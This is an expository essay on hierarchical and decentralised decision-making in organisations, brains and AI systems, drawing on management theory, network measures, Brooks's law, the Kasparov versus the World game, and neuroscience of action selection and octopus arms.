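# Hierarchical and Decentralised Decision-Making in Minds, Organisations and AI Systems

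## Command, consensus and compromise: the basic arrangements

Many systems that act as one consist of parts that each make choices. A company consists of people, a brain consists of nerve cells and regions, and a team of AI agents consists of language models that act in steps, using tools and the results of earlier steps. A system's architecture determines how the parts' choices become one action. It specifies which parts decide, which parts exchange information, and how their choices combine. Hierarchical architectures place some parts under the direction of others, while decentralised architectures have no single part that can direct all the others. Economists, political theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all compared the two, but they have largely used separate vocabularies, and they use the word "hierarchy" in different senses. The comparison also raises the practical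 question of why companies regularly grow by taking on new minds while brains apparently do not. The answer matters for the design of AI systems.

### Choosing a flour supplier

In a hypothetical bakery of twelve people, the owner directs a head baker and a shop manager. The head baker directs five bakers, and the shop manager directs four people at the counter and in the van. The bakery needs a new flour supplier, and three mills have sent offers. One is cheap, one always delivers on time, and one makes the best flour.

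In a chain of command, each part takes instructions from one superior, up to a single top. The bakers try the flours and tell the head baker what they think, while the counter staff tell the shop manager what customers will pay. The two managers report to the owner, who picks the punctual mill. The instruction goes back down, and everybody works with that flour, including the bakers who preferred another. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer whose 1916 book became a founding text of management theory, called this line of superiors the scalar chain. According to the University of Alberta's list of his principles, it is an error to leave the line of authority needlessly, but a worse one to keep to it when the business suffers.

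Consensus is a rule under which the group acts only on what all members, or a set large share of them, accept. The twelve meet, and nobody orders flour until all of them (or, say, ten) can accept the choice. If the van driver knows that the cheap mill's loading bay has a two-hour wait, the driver can hold up the decision until the others have dealt with the point. The meeting may end without a decision, in which case the bakery stays with its old supplier. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses a looser version of the rule. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, describes participants who hum for or against a proposal because the body aims to avoid majority rule. In Resnick's account, a lack of disagreement matters more than agreement. The group reaches rough consensus once it has addressed every issue, even if it has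 not accommodated every one, so an objector is entitled to an answer but cannot veto a proposal.

Compromise is a rule that combines conflicting preferences into one choice by voting, weighting or bargaining, so members may get less than they want. Suppose five people in a bakery favour the mill with the best flour, four the cheap mill and three the punctual one. On a simple count the mill with the best flour wins, although seven of the twelve wanted another. They could instead bargain and split the order between two mills. In everyday speech "consensus" can mean either consensus or compromise, and members of a group often give ground to reach a consensus. The two differ in that enough remaining objectors can stop the group from acting under consensus, whereas those who lose a majority vote must accept the result.

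The twelve could also skip the joint decision and let each of the six who bake order flour from whichever mill they prefer, without telling anyone. This is independent work with no exchange. It is quick, but the bakery would place six small orders at full price, and its bread would taste different depending on who was on shift. The arrangement would work well for choosing aprons, since one baker's choice does not affect another's.

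Most real organisations use a hybrid arrangement, which combines a chain of command with direct exchange or local decisions among the parts. For instance, a bakery owner sets a maximum price and lets the bakers agree on a mill.

### Talk, authority and the combining of opinions

The bakery stories change three things at once, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Channels determine who may talk to whom. Authority determines whose instructions the others must follow. The rule for combining opinions determines how twelve views become one order for flour.

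Each can vary while the others stay the same. The owner can let all twelve argue openly with each other and then decide alone, so the bakery still has one boss. Members of a club who vote by post have no boss, but they hardly talk and may never have met; they decide by counting votes. An owner may also promise to follow a staff vote. Voting then combines the group's opinions, but the owner keeps the authority because they can withdraw the promise later.

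Fayol saw the difference between communication channels and authority in practice. Firms insisted that departments deal with each other only through their heads, and according to the HRM Guide, the volume of work in each department grew rapidly as items travelled up and down the chain. His remedy was a "gang plank", which let juniors in different departments deal with each other directly. For example, a baker could ask the van driver when the flour will arrive. Neither gains power over the other, and both still answer to the same managers as before. Calling an organisation flat can therefore mean that everyone talks to each other, that no one commands, or that everyone votes.

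### Parts within parts

A second confusion concerns the word "hierarchy". In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used it for any system composed of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to some lowest level. Cells make up tissues, tissues make up organs, and a book has chapters, sections and sentences. He used a narrower term, "formal hierarchy", for the arrangement of a boss and subordinates, and remarked that even in human organisations it exists only on paper, since people have many dealings outside the lines of authority.

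People confuse containment with authority because the two often coincide. An army contains divisions, which contain smaller units, which contain soldiers, and its officers give orders to lower ranks. *Why we live in hierarchies* (Zafeiris and Vicsek, 2017) uses the army as an example of a system with both kinds of hierarchy. A comparison table in *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) separates the two, listing "army consisting of soldiers" under nested hierarchy and "military command" under flow hierarchy, in which higher levels influence lower ones. But knowing that a liver contains cells does not tell us which cell, if any, directs the rest. Zafeiris and Vicsek also point out that any nested structure can be drawn as a diagram of arrows, with one arrow for each case of a larger unit containing a smaller one. This is mathematically sound, but it can mislead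 readers because the diagram looks exactly like an organisation chart, while its arrows mean "contains" rather than "commands".

Containment can be useful without any commands. Simon illustrates this with a parable about two watchmakers who build watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus puts his together in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption at each part, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. (His simplified calculation leaves out the time Hora spends on the subassemblies he finishes; counting every part placed gives about two thousand.) No part of a watch directs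 any other, so the gain comes entirely from grouping.

Groupings in real systems also don't nest as cleanly as Hora's. Simon hoped that the connections between groups would be weak enough to ignore for most purposes. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought this a little optimistic because the effects of these connections are hard to predict in any general way.

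### Ranks that change with the matter in hand

Some systems have more than one ranking. In a bakery, the head baker outranks the counter staff on anything to do with bread, but on hygiene everybody, including the owner, might follow the counter assistant who holds the food-safety certificate. This is called heterarchy. The anthropologist Carole Crumley, in *Heterarchy*, defines it as a structure whose elements are unranked or could be ranked in several ways depending on what the system requires. She treats hierarchy as the special case with a single ranking.

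*Context-dependent hierarchies in pigeons* (Nagy, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2013) found that the same birds had a clear dominance hierarchy on the ground and a clear leadership hierarchy in flight, and that the two were completely independent. Computer vision recorded which bird dominated which on the ground, and miniature GPS devices recorded which bird followed which in the air. The Conversation's *Leaders, fliers and foragers* contrasts the pigeons with grey wolves and chacma baboons, among which the dominant animal may also lead the group.

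The term "heterarchy" is older than this use of it and first described a single nervous system. In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch considered an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This could not happen if values were amounts of a single thing, because A would have to contain more of it than C. McCulloch argued that such an animal need not be confused. A net of six neurons could reliably produce these circular preferences, though its wiring could not be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing. He mentioned that experimental aesthetics, economics and the study of conditioned reflexes had found circular preferences, but he gave no cases, so the paper is better read as a proof of possibility than as a finding about brains.

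Heterarchy and decentralisation overlap but are not the same. A heterarchy is also decentralised when nobody can reassign its ranks. If the bakery's owner handed out the hygiene role and can take it back, the owner can still direct everyone else, and the ranks shift only below the owner.

### Three things to measure

Comparing these arrangements takes some yardsticks, and three will do most of the work.

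Expandability is how much a system gains from a new part, compared with how much of the existing system must change to accommodate it. To measure it in the bakery, one would hire a thirteenth person and record how much more bread is sold per week and how many of the original twelve had to change their duties, contacts or instructions. It is better to report these numbers separately than as a ratio, which would be infinite if the new hire required no changes, even if he added very little bread. The test also needs repeating at different sizes, because the effect of a thirteenth hire is poor evidence about the effect of a hundredth.

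Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop the system, and to identify which part is responsible for an action. The most direct test of control is a drill in which one person orders the system to stop and another times how long the last part takes to shut down. To check accountability, an evaluator can sample past actions and measure the share for which anyone can name the person responsible.

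Network researchers have a measure that bears on the directing part. Mones and colleagues, in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks* (2012), proposed it, and Zafeiris and Vicsek set out how it works. For each part i, take the share of all the other parts that it can influence, directly or through intermediaries, and call this C(i). Then subtract every part's share from the largest share in the network, add up the differences, and divide by the number of parts less one:

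GRC = Σ [C_max − C(i)] / (N − 1)

The result, the global reaching centrality, runs from 0 to 1. In the bakery, the owner can reach all eleven others, so the owner's C is 1. The head baker's is 5/11, the shop manager's is 4/11, and everyone else's is 0. The sum is 112/11 and the score is 0.93. Over 1,000 simulated networks of each kind, trees averaged 0.997 and networks with randomly placed links averaged 0.058.

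The measure gives a score of 0 to very different arrangements. Rock-paper-scissors scores 0 because each element can reach both others round the circle, even though every pair has a clear winner. A bakery in which everybody influences everybody also scores 0, as does one in which nobody influences anybody, although the first might be a well-run cooperative and the second is six bakers working independently. Zafeiris and Vicsek accept that no measure of hierarchy suits every purpose. For control, C_max alone is probably more informative, since it shows whether any single part can reach all the rest. Even C_max describes only the routes an order could take, and whether people obey the order can be tested only in the drill.

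Coordination means making the parts' actions fit together. A simple way to measure it is to count misfits, such as two people ordering the same flour or a van leaving before the bread is ready. A stricter measure compares the result with the best the same people could have achieved under a perfect joint plan. This works in experiments, where the researcher can compute the best plan. Outside experiments, it is usually more realistic to give two arrangements the same job and compare their misfits.

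### Counting the links

As a group grows, it needs more communication links, and their number can be calculated without an experiment. If everyone in a group of n talks to everyone else, each member has n−1 partners. Each link joins two members, so the total is n(n−1)/2. A pure chain of command has the shape of a tree. According to *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), every member of a tree has exactly one link from above except the head, who has none. The total is therefore n−1.

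| Members | Links, everyone to everyone | Links, tree | Next member adds, everyone to everyone | Next member adds, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 66 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 100 | 1 |

A newcomer to a fully connected group of a hundred people adds a hundred relationships to maintain, whereas a newcomer to a chain of command adds only one, with their superior. By this measure the chain of command looks far easier to expand, which is a large part of the case for it.

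However, it leaves out the traffic between people. Suppose each pair in the bakery has one matter to settle and every matter must follow the line of command. A baker's question to the van driver then passes through the head baker, the owner and the shop manager, taking four links instead of one. Of the 66 matters, the owner must relay 30, the shop manager 34 and the head baker 40. If the bakery hires a sixth baker, the tree gains only one link, but the head baker must relay 51 matters and the owner 35. In the fully connected bakery, the same hire gives each of the original twelve people one more matter to settle and none to relay.

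Redrawing the tree only moves the burden of relaying messages. Without the two managers, the owner's span of control (the number of subordinates one superior directs) would be eleven. No message would travel more than two links, but messages between any of the 55 pairs of staff would have to go through the owner. Fayol's planks are a less demanding remedy. Each plank adds one link to the eleven and spares up to three people from handling a matter, without changing the line of authority.

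## The argument that a company can add minds and a brain cannot

A bakery with twelve employees can hire a thirteenth within a week, and the largest companies employ more than a million people. No brain grows by taking in part of another person's brain. Someone designing an AI system to become more capable over time might therefore want to model it on a company. The argument has the following steps.

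1. A company consists of whole minds, which language, roles and contracts join together.
2. A new mind can therefore join without anyone having to rebuild the others.
3. A brain has no such joints.
4. The difference is one of architecture, and the company's architecture is a chain of command.
5. So people who want an AI system to grow should build it like a company.

The argument has no established author, though parts of it appear in print. The most similar argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers systems made up of many smaller intellects. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists adding intellects and organising them better as two ways to improve such a system. It also notes that a digital mind could use many more components than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human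 action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of how groups outperform individuals, comes close to the claim about joints when it observes that nobody can easily separate a human being into cognitive modules. Neither text attributes a company's growth to its chain of command. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that an AI could enlarge a single brain instead of hiring, which is a reason to doubt the conclusion.

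The claim about brains is a question for neuroscience, but anyone can check the claims about companies against ordinary firms.

### Whole minds and thin joints

Companies have to hire whole people, which AI Impacts counts as a limit on how organisations can be designed. A bakery that hires a driver for his sense of direction, for example, also gets his dislike of early mornings. Employees also bring their own aims. *The UFAI among us*, an essay that treats corporations as AI architectures with human components, points out that a company cannot change its employees' values at will or even bring them into line with its own. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for the company because he fears being personally liable.

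The benefit is that the joints can be very thin. "Get more flour by Thursday" is enough instruction for a new baker, who supplies what the sentence leaves out. The baker already knows what flour is, can find the mill's telephone number and will realise that Thursday matters because of the weekend. A component without general abilities would need a much more detailed connection to the others. The first premise therefore also explains why language works as a joint, since there is a whole mind at each end.

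The argument also leaves out that much of what holds a company together is stored in procedures, records and software, which remain when people leave. *Superintelligence 5* describes a thief taking chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else could. The company's contribution came months or years earlier, when somebody worked out where to post staff and what they should do. A new guard can use that planning without having met the people who did it.

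### What a newcomer costs the others

A new mind can join a company "without anyone having to rebuild the others" in the sense that nobody's brain needs altering, but other people's work may have to change. AI Impacts mentions ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. An eleventh would barely change the other ten's work. It also mentions a hospital, which can perform more kinds of procedure than any one person in it. A surgeon with a new speciality would widen that range, but she would need operating time, trained nurses and colleagues who know which patients to send her.

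Adding people to a software project takes a relatively large amount of coordination. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, stated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule, known as Brooks's law, an outrageous oversimplification. Adding people can delay a project because experienced members have to stop and train the newcomers, the team has to divide the work again, and there are more people to keep informed.

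Suppose four programmers have eight person-months of work left, so they will finish in two months. Their manager adds two people. Two of the original four spend the whole first month training them, and redividing the work adds another person-month. At the end of that month, the team has done two person-months of work and has seven left. Six people need about 1.2 months to do that, so the project takes 2.2 months instead of two. If the team had started with 24 person-months of work left, adding the same two people would have shortened the project from six months to about 4.8. In this example, training and redividing the work take up three person-months in both cases, but only the longer project lasts long enough for the new people to make up for that.

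A newcomer may also need time working with a group before contributing fully. In one of the experiments that AI Impacts surveys, McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly formed groups. Earlier research had found no difference between newly formed groups and individuals. This is evidence about only one task, but it suggests that some of a group's ability comes from its members' experience with each other, which a company can't acquire by hiring.

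The premise therefore holds for minds, though only sometimes for jobs. A company can nearly always add another person, but how much the existing staff must change depends on how much of the newcomer's work is connected to theirs.

### Growth without anyone at the top

The argument's weakest step is crediting the chain of command for a company's ability to add minds. Several kinds of system add minds at least as easily as companies do, though nobody directs all their members.

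Markets are the clearest example. A woman who opens a bakery on a street that already has one doesn't need a superior to assign her a role. She sees what flour costs and what bread sells for, and the mill and the customers adjust to her through the same prices. AI Impacts lists markets among the ways of combining information from many individuals.

In an open-source software project, a stranger can read the code, write a correction and submit it in a standard form. Automatic tests check whether it breaks anything. The maintainers decide whether to accept it, so they have authority over their own version, but they cannot order volunteers to work. The licence also lets anyone who dislikes their decisions copy the code and start a rival version.

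A scientific field grows in a similar way. Funders and professors influence what people study, but no office directs all the world's chemists. A newcomer publishes a paper that states its methods and cites earlier work, and strangers can build on it. *Reinventing Discovery*, a Physics Today review of a book by the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen, reports his view that online communities above a critical size can scale up collective intelligence in disciplines with a "shared praxis". This roughly means an accepted way of working and of telling good results from bad.

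All three have a standard interface, a fixed form for each member's contribution that lets the others use it without knowing how it was produced. Companies have interfaces too, such as job descriptions, order forms and recipes, and these probably explain more of their ability to add people than the chain of command does. Two bakeries might have the same chain of command, but one posts its recipes on the wall while the other relies on the head baker's memory. A new baker would become useful within days at the first but spend months asking questions at the second.

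Command is still useful because a market produces prices, not a plan. A commenter on AI Impacts' article points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-run asset market and get a design for a thorium reactor. Similarly, Arbital says that prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can combine many people's forecasts about the near future, but that there is no known equivalent for combining their sense of strategy. A bakery with one van needs a single route, which the owner can choose. The owner can also write down the recipes and make everybody follow them.

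However, a single chooser creates a bottleneck. *The UFAI among us* describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at adding up small agreements among many employees' judgements. The essay offers no measurements, but it describes a real risk that a company may hire many observant people and still act on what only a few of them notice.

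So a chain of command is one way to establish an interface and to combine many contributions into a single plan. Adding minds does not require a chain of command, and having one is not enough without a workable interface.

### Whether more minds mean more ability

Growing in size is different from growing in ability. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021) describes Gibrat's hypothesis of proportional effect as perhaps the most prominent theory of how public companies grow. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that a firm's expected percentage growth does not depend on its size. Even if this were exactly true, we could not infer from it whether a firm of 10,000 people can solve problems that a firm of 1,000 cannot.

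Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

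Companies most resemble the collective form of superintelligence, but they fall short of Bostrom's standard for it. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a system that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains, which excludes today's companies. AISafety.info, an introductory AI safety website, so calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

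A formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl shows how sequential work limits the gain from numbers. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a tenth of the work is unavoidably sequential, so *s* = 0.1.

| Workers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
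| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

The second worker raises the speed-up by 0.82 and the hundredth by less than 0.01. No number of workers can raise it to 10, because the sequential tenth of the job still takes a tenth of the original time. The formula also overestimates the speed-up, because it leaves out the time spent on training, dividing the work and communicating, which are the delays behind Brooks's law. However, it assumes a fixed job. A company that doubles its staff usually bakes more bread rather than the same loaves in less time, so its total output can keep growing after the time for each loaf has stopped falling.

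Attention may set another limit. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology on four lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that researchers can read only so many papers, so most of what a larger field produces goes unnoticed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), described how the first simple experiments led to much harder ones. The count appeared only in a comment, and both explanations fit it. If the commenter is even partly right, though, a standard interface can make it easy to join a field while new members' work still goes unnoticed.

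### Breadth, depth and the debate about corporations

Some writers think this understates what groups already are. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, considers the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small and argues that corporations are artificial intelligent agents with which people already share the world. MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, says groups of people are superintelligences because they can do things far beyond any individual, and regrets that people build them ad hoc and spend little time designing them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the imagined dangers of superintelligent AI to modern capitalism, which pursues money as relentlessly as the AI in the stories pursues its goal. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) criticises Chiang's article but partly accepts the comparison, treating evolution,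 capitalism and politics as processes that optimise for something.

Chiang's comparison is mostly about goals. On ability, Arbital argues that companies are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel and roughly human at the rest. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Arbital also argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

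Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reaches a similar view by considering the different skills of a company's members. A rocket company can employ one person who understands engines and another who understands aerodynamics. This gives the company broader expertise than any human has, but not necessarily a better understanding of engines than its best engine designer has.

He made a simple model for creative ideas, which people cannot easily split into parts. Each person's idea has a random quality, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the team keeps the best one. He reported average results of about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. Those figures are too low for a standard deviation of 20, which gives averages of about 111, 150 and 165. His conclusion still holds, because going from one person to a hundred improves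 the best idea by an average of 50 points, while adding the next 900 people improves it by only 15.

Miles himself considers the model too favourable to companies, for two reasons. Colleagues' ideas tend to resemble each other, so a hundred people do not provide a hundred independent attempts. The team must also recognise the best idea, and in a chain of command the people at the top have to see that it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it was more or less the winning move. Miles thinks a company playing Go would have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

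Laboratory studies give this view some support. In an experiment by Shaw (1932), which AI Impacts includes in its survey, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals, but no individual or group solved the last two problems. Taylor and Faust (1952) found that groups did better than individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. These studies tested small groups on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about a company that has years to organise itself.

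Shaw's experiment also hints at how a group might do better than its best member. On the two unsolved problems, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually somebody other than the proposer had rejected them. Group members can therefore catch mistakes that the person making them has missed. A reader's comment on AISafety.info's article goes much further, proposing that sufficiently clever organisation could make many human-level minds emulate a greater one, with gains in depth and perhaps in speed. This depends on whether someone can divide a deep problem into pieces that ordinary minds can handle, and a famous game of chess offers some evidence.

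### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, whom most people regarded as the reigning chess champion, played White over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. The World Team, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, chose Black's moves by plurality vote. Three years earlier another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd that decided by majority vote, and the organisers wanted to avoid a repeat. They recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves and set up a bulletin board for discussion. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move, and the World Team had 36 hours for analysis, voting and checking the vote.

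Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Miles and Arbital both cite the result as an example of a huge group failing to combine its members' intelligence into something deeper.

The course of the game suggests a different reading. On move 10, the 15-year-old Irina Krush found a queen move that had not appeared in any recorded game. She persuaded another of the four advisers to recommend it too, and it won 53% of the vote. The move made the position far more complicated, and many commentators thought that Black stood at least equal a few moves later. Krush then began keeping a tree of possible continuations, adding suggestions and refutations from the bulletin board. On move 18, the three other advisers all recommended moving a knight, but the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had found a subtle pawn move. Bulletin board users examined it, Krush recommended it, and it won the vote by 43%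 to 35%.

Nielsen argues in *Kasparov versus the World* that this process made the World Team stronger than any of its players, and arguably stronger than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. If so, Miles and Arbital have drawn the wrong comparison, because a team can surpass its best member and still lose to a better player outside it. The relevant test would be a match between the World Team and Khalifman or Krush playing alone, but nobody held one.

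A single game cannot show how strong the team was. It is also hard to treat this one as a comparison of many minds with one, because many of the World's players used chess programs and Kasparov consulted two assistants. Kasparov could also read the team's open discussion, so it helped him as well as them. There is better evidence that the game was unusually hard for him, since he said he had never put as much effort into any other. Karpov's easy win suggests that voting alone did not make the World Team strong, although the two events may have differed in other ways.

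The game also bears on whether a group needs a commander. According to Nielsen, the World Team played Krush's recommended move every time between moves 10 and 50, and Kasparov claimed that his real opponent had been Smart Chess, her management team. Krush rejected this and pointed to the other contributors. She was the centre of communication, but she had no authority over anyone, and the voters could have ignored her on any move. Her tree served as the team's interface, because a stranger who had studied one line for an evening could add it as a branch without anyone having to change the other branches. The arrangement had weaknesses that a commander might have avoided. Physics Today reports that the team's 51st move came after someone had compromised the voting system, and that the move gave Kasparov the advantage he converted into a win.

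If Nielsen is right, the World Team gained depth because a chess position divides into lines of play that different people can examine, and because the team had 36 hours for every move. With one second a move, its 50,000 members could not have helped each other. It is much less clear how anyone could have divided the invention of general relativity among ten thousand physicists, however long they had.

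## How a brain decides, and why it does not take new members

More than 50,000 chess players pooled their efforts against Kasparov, whose brain was itself a system of many parts. A human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, none of which can play chess. The claim that a brain cannot add minds assumes that a new part would have nowhere to attach, and whether that is true depends on how the brain's existing parts settle on one action.

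### Command or competition

A hungry, thirsty animal that glimpses a predator cannot eat, drink and flee at the same time. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this a selection problem, because several systems need the same limited resource at once. They propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, evolved to settle such conflicts. The systems for feeding, drinking and escape each send a signal that reflects how urgent their need is. The basal ganglia normally stop all of these systems from controlling the muscles, and release the one with the strongest signal. Even a faint sign of a predator can outweigh serious hunger. The selected system's signal also gets a small boost. Without it, an equally hungry and thirsty animal might dither between food and water.

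A selector like this has less authority than a boss. It works like a clerk who keeps the key to a bakery's only van and gives it to whoever has the most urgent delivery. The clerk can refuse anyone the van but does not tell anyone how to bake or drive.

The main argument for such a clerk, or central selector, is that it needs less wiring. Competitors could instead suppress each other directly, with the most active one silencing the rest. Every pair would then have to be connected, as in a bakery where everyone talks to everyone, but with two one-way links per pair. Twelve competitors would need 132 links, and a thirteenth would add 24. With a central selector, each competitor needs one link in and one link out, so twelve need 24 and a thirteenth adds two. Jellyfish largely manage without central selectors, but Prescott, in *Modelling Natural Intelligence*, argues that the resources that connections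 require may have forced vertebrates to evolve them as their brains grew.

A newly evolved behaviour could connect to the selector with two connections, provided that it signalled its urgency on the same scale as the others. This amounts to a standard interface, which is a problem for the claim that brains have no joints where new parts could attach. However, evolution uses the interface over many generations, and no individual animal can use it to recruit new members.

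Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, report that researchers now widely accept that the basal ganglia play some role in basic selection. Where candidate actions compete is less settled. *Turning decisions into actions*, a 2022 commentary on recordings from several brain regions, describes an account in which the actions compete in the areas of the cortex that control movement, while part of the basal ganglia mainly signals urgency. Rising urgency intensifies the competition until one action wins.

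### How the evidence adds up

Urgency alone does not tell an animal which way to jump. As *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* notes, researchers often model a decision as the accumulation of evidence up to a threshold. A simple version keeps a running total *x*, adds incoming evidence *s*, and lets old evidence fade:

dx/dt = −x/τ + s(t)

The animal acts when *x* reaches the threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. The constant τ sets how long evidence continues to affect *x*.

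Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, trained 15 mice to watch drifting stripes whose speed fluctuated every 50 milliseconds, and to lick a spout when the speed rose and stayed up. A decay time constant (τ) of about 0.25 seconds fitted the animals' behaviour, so about 37% of the effect of a brief burst of speed remained after a quarter of a second and 2% after a second. The researchers recorded from 51 brain regions and found evidence accumulating in parallel in the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and parts of the midbrain and thalamus. In six mice that saw the same stripes without learning the task, the visual signals hardly spread beyond the visual system.

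A larger survey, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain areas. The mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen, and activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. The picture was more likely to appear on one side than the other, and *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* found that at least 20% to 30% of regions, including early visual ones, carried information about which side the mouse expected.

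This doesn't prove that all these regions help to decide, because a region may carry a copy of a decision made elsewhere, just as everyone in a bakery may know which mill the owner picked. Switching a region off is a better test, and Meshulam and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers silenced supposed decision areas without much effect on behaviour. At least some of those areas are therefore dispensable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of them makes the decisions alone.

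Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, applies a similar picture to conscious thought. Many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for a small shared workspace. Whatever enters it becomes available to all the others at once, so a person who notices a smell of burning can name it, remember the oven and stand up. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published mixed results from tests on 256 people. The frontal cortex held some information about what people saw, as the theory requires, but the researchers mostly failed to find the burst of activity that the theory predicted when a picture disappeared.

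A brain is partly hierarchical. Redgrave and colleagues describe selection at several levels, where the choice to flee narrows the choice of movements, and the choice of movement narrows the choice of muscles. But nobody has identified a part that can direct all the others. On present evidence, a brain is a decentralised system in which some parts have strong power to settle conflicts between others, so it is a poor example of either a pure hierarchy or a system of equals.

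### Whether the parts are agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described a mind as a society of agents, each too simple to have a mind of its own. He argued that intelligence comes from the way these agents work together. When a child builds a tower, an agent called Builder activates others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Another agent, Wrecker, competes with Builder and prompts the child to knock the tower down.

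Neuroscientists have been less keen on the idea than computer scientists. A region of the brain may have its own abilities and tendencies without having a goal. The visual cortex, for example, detects edges but has no preference for seeing them. The mouse recordings add to this doubt, because the same populations of neurons both weigh the evidence and prepare the movement, and training determines which neurons take part. If Builder exists, it may be a pattern of activity spread over many regions, in which case a surgeon could not remove it or transplant one from a donor.

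Describing part of a brain as a subagent (a part that can itself be described as having goals or making choices) is still useful in some cases. Hunger can push an animal towards food by many routes and keep pushing when one of them fails, which is roughly what people mean by a goal. Calling the feeding system a subagent predicts that persistence, while the same label adds no predictions about the visual cortex. Even the feeding system is much less of an agent than a baker, who could leave and work somewhere else.

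### Octopuses and divided brains

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, and about two thirds of them are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's brain and one of its arms, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord. The arm stretched out with a bend travelling towards the tip, almost exactly as it does when a living octopus reaches for something. The arm's circuits evidently hold the programme for the movement, and the brain needs only to start and aim it.

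In a 2011 experiment, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested how far an octopus's brain can guide an arm. The octopus had to put one arm through a transparent maze to reach food that it could see but that the arm could not smell or touch on the way. Octopuses learned to do this, so what the eyes see can steer a single arm. The arms seem to handle the details of movement themselves but take a destination from the brain, which makes them less independent than the claim that an octopus has nine minds suggests. Octopuses can also regrow a lost arm, complete with its nerve cord. The brain accepts the replacement, but this is not a new member from outside, because the body grew it in place according to the same plan.

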